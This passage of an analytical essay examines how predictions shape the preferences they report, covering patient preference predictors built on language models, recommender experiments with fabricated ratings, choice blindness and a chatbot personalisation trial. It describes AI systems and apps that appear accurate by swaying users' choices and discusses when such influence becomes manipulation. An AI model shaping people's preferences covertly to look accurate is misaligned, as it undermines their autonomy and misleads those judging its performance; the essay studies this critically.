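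Researchers also know little about how these preferences form. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that most tracked wishes about particular treatments. They call for research that follows older people as they construct a broader range of preferences.

### Predicting from other people or from the patient's own words

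In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and record facts such as their age and sex. An algorithm would then output, for an unconscious patient, what similar people tend to want. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that this could be about as accurate as asking relatives. It could also help patients who have no one to speak for them.

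Critics objected that the patient's own values and reasons would play no part. Earp and colleagues responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), which proposes further training a language model on material specific to the patient, such as his past treatment decisions, emails, medical records and, if he agreed, social media posts.

By early 2026 nobody had completed and formally tested such a system. But Starke and Jox, who had criticised the proposal, helped build a related prototype with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers considered that at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. As with digital twins, the figure means little until we know how often a program would be right if it predicted the majority's answer for everyone.

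Researchers can test such programs by asking competent people about imagined illnesses and comparing their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues accept that this doesn't solve the underlying problem, but argue that no better test is available and that this one treats algorithms and relatives alike. The test is a fair way to compare how well each predicts people's answers. But many of those people may never have considered a ventilator before, so they may construct a preference only when asked.

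The test also doesn't match what Earp and colleagues want the program to predict. In reply to a question from Schwan, they say it should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's values, even if he would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient whose terror of needles stopped him from agreeing to intravenous medicine while he was competent. They would not withhold the medicine for that reason. This makes the standard more definite, because it excludes irrational fears, weakness of will and passing moods. But under this standard, a program that correctly predicted the patient's refusal would be wrong, and a test based on people's stated choices would still mark it as right.

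Such a program would also need to tell a passing mood from a change in values. Martin's low spirits have lasted two years. The program should set aside his recent refusals if those low spirits count as a mood, but follow the refusals if the low spirits reflect what he now values. His emails may show in detail how he felt without showing which description is correct.

Sharadin raises a different problem. Irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness or choice of words, can substantially change a language model's output, so it is hard to say which output is the model's prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also subject to such framing effects, and that combining the outputs from many prompts may reduce the problem.

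Combining outputs from different prompts gives a steadier answer, but that answer depends on which prompts are included, just as the engineer's average depended on which procedures we counted. A steady answer could also misrepresent Martin, if he would have given different answers to different doctors. If the program's answers vary, that could reflect his ambivalence or only the program's sensitivity to wording.

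### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, Alice had written to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. Her family can read that message, so they don't need a prediction. Training a model on it would also remove useful context, such as who she was writing to and whether she was joking.

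If Alice wrote nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns it learned from other people. Marchegiani's deliberately odd example is a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. Even a correct prediction would rest on the kind of evidence the personalised version was supposed to replace. Her family might still trust it more, because they would believe it came from Alice's own words.

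Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, but recently told a friend that she was having doubts. She kept expressing her old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the old view, because it appears more often. Earp and colleagues have suggested giving more weight to some sources during training, but that doesn't help here, since both views come from recent private conversations.

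She proposes a program that searches the patient's messages and shows the relevant statements word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

Her dilemma is most convincing when the evidence is clear or missing, but much of the evidence people leave behind is unclear. Martin's back operation, his refusal of heart surgery and his remarks about his family all bear on the ventilator, but none is a stated preference about it. An algorithm might combine many such clues better than an exhausted family could, especially as surrogates are often wrong. Whether it can is an empirical question that the dilemma leaves open.

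Searching for statements also involves some prediction. In Marchegiani's mock-up of search results, the program lists Alice's organ donor registration as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and a remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Each classification is a guess about what Alice would have concluded. But if the evidence conflicts, a list of her statements is less misleading than the single output "Alice wants to stay on life support". The list shows her family what she might have built a preference from, without implying that she had already built one.

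Even a clear message may not express a decision. Marchegiani reports Annoni's view that respecting autonomy requires the patient to have expressed a preference through an act of self-determination, such as writing an advance directive. A remark to a friend about a case in the news may show only an attitude. Marchegiani replies that some private conversations do end in a decision, and that a search could find it.

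A program could be more useful while the patient can still answer. Earp and colleagues imagine a person having a long interview with an AI about her medical preferences and values, and a model could draw on that interview later. The interview would record some preferences and help construct others, because a person who had never thought about ventilators would have to start thinking about them. If she reached a decision and kept to it, she would have a stored ranking, which her family could read in the transcript without needing a prediction.

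Ballantyne and Style suggest using a predictor to fill in a draft advance directive, which the person could approve or edit. If Martin had received one before his stroke, he could have crossed out whatever was wrong, and his daughter would have had his decision instead of a guess. But he might have accepted an answer about ventilators mainly because it was already on the form.

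## Predictions that shape the preference they report

Suppose Martin had received that draft directive before his stroke, with "refuse" already filled in beside the question about ventilators. He has never thought about ventilators. He reads the answer, thinks of some reasons to agree with it and signs. If the program's developers compare its guess with his signed form, they will count the prediction as correct.

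Martin formed his answer partly from the guess, so the two were likely to match. The sociologist Robert Merton coined *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948 for a false belief that makes itself come true, as when a rumour that a sound bank is failing starts a run that ruins it. Martin's case may be different, because the bank was sound when the rumour began, while he may have had no view on ventilators for the prediction to be wrong about.

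A predictor can score well by influencing the choices it predicts, even if it knows nothing about the people making them. Suppose a careers app labels one of two jobs "your best match" for users who have no preference between them. Without the label, half the users would pick each job. If the label raises the chance that they pick the labelled job to 70%, the app will be right 70% of the time even if it tosses a coin to decide which job to label. A second app could get the same score while keeping its predictions hidden if it had discovered which job each user already tends to pick. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether an app has learned anything about its users.

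One way to tell the apps apart is to ask people what they prefer before showing them the prediction. The coin-tossing app's score would then fall to 50%, while the other app's would stay at 70%. Another way is to switch the prediction that some people see. If people agree with switched predictions as often as with original ones, the prediction is producing the agreement.

Asking people what they prefer before showing them a prediction can create a preference that they then keep, so they may be harder to influence than people who haven't answered yet. Showing people an altered prediction measures how much it influences their answers, but not whether the original was right. To learn both, researchers need some people to answer without seeing any prediction and others to answer after seeing an original or altered one.

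### Stars that were never predicted

Cosley, Lam and colleagues altered predictions on MovieLens in 2003. Members re-rating films mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction. When they saw a supposed prediction one star above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings moved in the same direction. But they had watched the films some time ago, so they may have relied on the prediction because they didn't remember the films well.

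Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, had people rate programmes and jokes straight after seeing them. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. On average, people who saw the high number gave the episode 3.48 stars, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and those who saw no number gave it 3.22.

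Other participants saw the number only after the episode had finished. Their average ratings were 3.43 and 2.88, so the timing made no detectable difference. A number shown afterwards can't have changed how funny the episode seemed while people were watching it. The researchers concluded that the number affects people as they work out their answer, as the constructed-preference thesis would predict. But we would expect the same ratings if people had a settled liking for the episode and the number biased how they turned it into stars, so the ratings can't distinguish the two explanations. It would have helped to know whether people who saw the high number were also more likely to watch another episode.

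The experiment also varied how reliable the system sounded. When people read that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, which was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how much people trust the system. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, and their ratings varied so widely that the 0.45-star difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

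Two further experiments used a real recommender. In one, 197 people rated television shows they knew, and the system then picked a show they hadn't seen and predicted their rating for it. In the other, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then read 40 new ones with predictions. The researchers displayed some predictions accurately and raised or lowered others. The table shows how far people's ratings were, on average, from the system's original prediction:

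| What people saw | Television shows | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction raised by 1.5 stars | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| Original prediction | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| No prediction | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Prediction lowered by 1.5 stars | −0.12 | −0.53 |

The researchers also altered the predictions for some jokes by half a star or one star. The effect on ratings grew steadily with the size of the change, at about 0.35 stars for every star added or removed. The correlation between the alteration and the rating averaged 0.37 but varied widely across people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

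### How much accuracy the display adds

A simple way to describe the pull is

*rating* = (1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *d*

where *a* is the rating a person would have given without seeing a prediction, *d* is the prediction she sees and *k* is the strength of the pull. Suppose a woman would have given a film two stars, the system displays four, and *k* is 0.35, as in the joke experiment. She gives the film 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 = 2.7 stars. The system was wrong by two stars, but its recorded error is only 1.3.

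Seeing the original prediction brought people's ratings only slightly closer to it for jokes, and no closer for television shows. The standard deviation of the gap between rating and prediction was 0.97 stars with the prediction shown and 1.07 without it for jokes, and 0.96 with it and 0.94 without it for television shows. If the formula fully explained the ratings, showing the prediction should have narrowed the gap much more. One possible reason it didn't is that much of the variation is noise from converting opinions into stars, which a displayed number would not reduce. These experiments therefore give good evidence that altered predictions change ratings, but much less evidence that displaying ordinary predictions makes a recommender look more accurate.

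Even a modest pull could matter over time, because recommenders train on people's ratings. Suppose the woman watches the film again every year, and the system updates its prediction to her latest rating. If her liking for the film stays at two stars, her ratings will fall from 2.7 to about 2.2 and then 2.1, and the system's predictions will approach her actual opinion. But if each rating becomes the starting point for her next one, her ratings and the system's predictions will both stay at 2.7. The system will then accurately predict an opinion that its first mistake helped create. Some arbitrary prices still affected people's valuations weeks later, so such effects may not always wear off.

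### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Martin might also have accepted the suggested answer because he thought it followed from something he had said. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, considered companies that measure a customer's preferences and then personalise their offers. He suggested that, because these preferences are often ill-defined, the customer's response to an offer may depend on how easily she can identify the preferences she stated when the company measured them.

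For example, a shop could ask a customer directly how much she cares about a laptop's weight, or have her choose between 20 pairs of laptops and calculate the answer from her choices. If both methods led the shop to recommend the same laptop, it would suit her equally well. But on Kramer's hypothesis, she might like the recommendation more after the direct question, because she could see that it matched what she had said. Her approval would then be partly a judgement that the shop had listened to her, so it would be weaker evidence that she would enjoy using the laptop.

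People can also be mistaken about what they said. In an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he had used a card trick to give them the photograph they had not chosen.

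Participants spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when suspicions they reported afterwards are included. Participants who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. They later found a similar effect with jam and tea in a supermarket. Even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps.

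People can miss a swap even when they had a preference, because they rarely have to check that they received the photograph they pointed to and may have trusted the experimenter. A more relevant question is whether the false feedback changes what they prefer afterwards. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again. After a swap they hadn't noticed, people became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Selection may explain part of this, since people probably miss a swap more often when they like both faces about equally, and those are also the choices they are most likely to change anyway.

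Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found a similar effect for political opinions in 2018. They secretly altered some of the participants' survey answers and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants' opinions moved towards those answers, and the change was still detectable a week later. An app that showed its users the message "you said you wanted interesting work" could have the same effect if its record was wrong. The users might agree, find reasons for the answer, and give it themselves next time.

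### Does choosing something make people like it more?

A recommendation could also influence a person through the choice it leads to. If the engineer takes job A because the app recommended it, and people come to like what they choose, her later satisfaction will make the app look better at detecting her preferences than it was.

Psychologists have studied this effect since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Researchers called this the *spreading of alternatives* and usually explained it as a way to reduce the discomfort of giving something up. They used the same design for half a century.

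In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that the design would produce a spread even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman's lasting liking is 7 for a print of a harbour and 5 for a print of a forest, but because her ratings are noisy she gives both a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose. She takes the harbour, which she likes more. When she rates the prints again, she will on average give them 7 and 5, so the harbour seems to have gained a point and the forest to have lost one. Her liking for each print stayed the same, and the choice only revealed a difference that the noise in her first ratings had hidden.

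A person who prefers the forest will produce a spread in the other direction, but both people add to the average because researchers always subtract the rejected print from the chosen one. Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people rank the items twice before choosing. These people's rankings also spread apart in the direction of their later choice, which could not have caused the change.

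Later researchers used designs that avoid the problem. One design subtracts the spread found in people who rate everything twice before choosing. Another prevents the choice from revealing an existing preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people that they would choose between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen showed no destinations, so people's preferences could not have guided their choice. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had picked. Their ratings did not change in this way when a computer chose for them.

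Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies with such controls in 2021 and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does change liking, though the older experiments could not have shown it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, cites research suggesting that this happens most often when initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A prediction is also most likely to influence the choice in those cases.

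The holiday experiment suggests that it matters who makes the choice. If the app recommends job A and the engineer clicks "accept", she has made a choice and may come to like the job more as a result, which might not happen if the app assigned her to it. To find out how much of her satisfaction comes from a good match, the company would need some people who took a job for reasons unrelated to the app's prediction. For instance, it could randomly recommend one of the two jobs to people it expected to suit both.

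### Five days with a chatbot

Chatbots can influence people over many conversations, so an experiment with a single displayed rating may miss part of their effect. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

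- a chatbot with no information about the person
- a chatbot with a summary of the person's earlier conversations
- a chatbot with a description based on a long survey the person had completed beforehand

Participants rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them, but many of the changes over the five days were about the same whichever version people used. They felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and more useful. Compared with before the study, they also thought it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots or seek friendship from them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to repeated exposure.

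The trial had no group that spent five days without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the change came from using one. People might have answered differently the second time because they had spent a week thinking about relationships or had become used to the questions. The random assignment does show that personalisation made little difference to most of these outcomes.

After the first session, however, people with either personalised chatbot said they were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the generic one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But the version that used earlier conversations had none to draw on in the first session. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions to personalise its replies may explain the difference, in which case people were reacting to its manner.

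People who had the generic chatbot or the one that remembered conversations also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. With friends and experts, this did not happen to people whose chatbot used the survey. The decline is again hard to interpret because every group had a chatbot, but the difference between the versions suggests that the design of a personalised system can affect whom people want to turn to.

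The study measured attitudes to chatbots and to advice, but did not test whether people's preferences about their own relationships moved towards what the chatbot suggested. It still exposes a weakness in a common experimental design. A company that compares a personalised chatbot with a generic one will miss any influence that both have. People who used the generic chatbot may already want something different from what they would have wanted without it.

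### Advice, influence and manipulation

Not every influence on a preference is objectionable. Teachers try to interest pupils in things they didn't care about before, and a friend who tells the engineer that job A sounds more like her may help her decide. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences too. They argue that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and govern how their systems change them.

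It is hard to say which influences are acceptable. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) puts more emphasis on secrecy, describing manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

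The television experiment shows how these tests apply to a predicted rating. Before someone watches an episode, an honest prediction gives her a reason to expect to enjoy it, because it draws on the reactions of people with similar tastes. Afterwards, she knows how much she enjoyed it, and the prediction adds little. Yet the number influenced people's ratings just as much when they saw it after watching as when they saw it before, so they probably were not treating it only as evidence. They could see the number, but they may not have noticed its effect on them, and they did not know that the researchers had made it up.

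Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on AI systems:

- The system should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- The person should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- The system should change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is uncertain what she wants, it should keep her options open.

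Requiring her to endorse the result can run into the same problem as a self-confirming prediction. If the app persuades the engineer to care more about salary, she may later approve of having taken the better-paid job because of the preferences the app gave her. But asking only what she would have approved of beforehand would rule out much education, since people often come to value things they could not have appreciated earlier.

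The limit on influence is meant to help here. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences at each time with those she would have had under a *baseline*, such as a system that intervened as little as possible. They limit both the difference at any one time and the sum of the differences over time. This resembles an experiment with a control group and has the advantage of making the comparison explicit.

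As written, though, the limit would miss the influence of the coin-tossing careers app. When the app recommends job A, the chance that a user picks A rises from 50% to 70%, and when it recommends job B, that chance falls to 30%. The average is still 50%, as it would be without the app, so the formula gives an influence of zero even though the app has swayed every user. To detect this, developers would have to compare people's preferences separately for each recommendation. The maximum at any one time also fails in its stated purpose of limiting speed, because it measures how far a person is from the baseline, not how quickly she got there.

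Choosing the baseline is harder than repairing the formula. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software, since a good tutor is supposed to change what pupils care about. It also accepts that minimal intervention is a poor baseline where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. An earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues avoids choosing between a person's old and new preferences by approving a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference she might have. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test, and that the test may often recommend it.

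We can reduce the program's influence on Martin without settling which baseline is right. His doctor could give him a blank form first and let him answer the question about ventilators or leave it open. She could then show him the program's guess and the remarks it was based on, and ask whether he wanted to change anything. If he changed his answer, the form would show both versions, and she could ask him why while he was still able to tell her.
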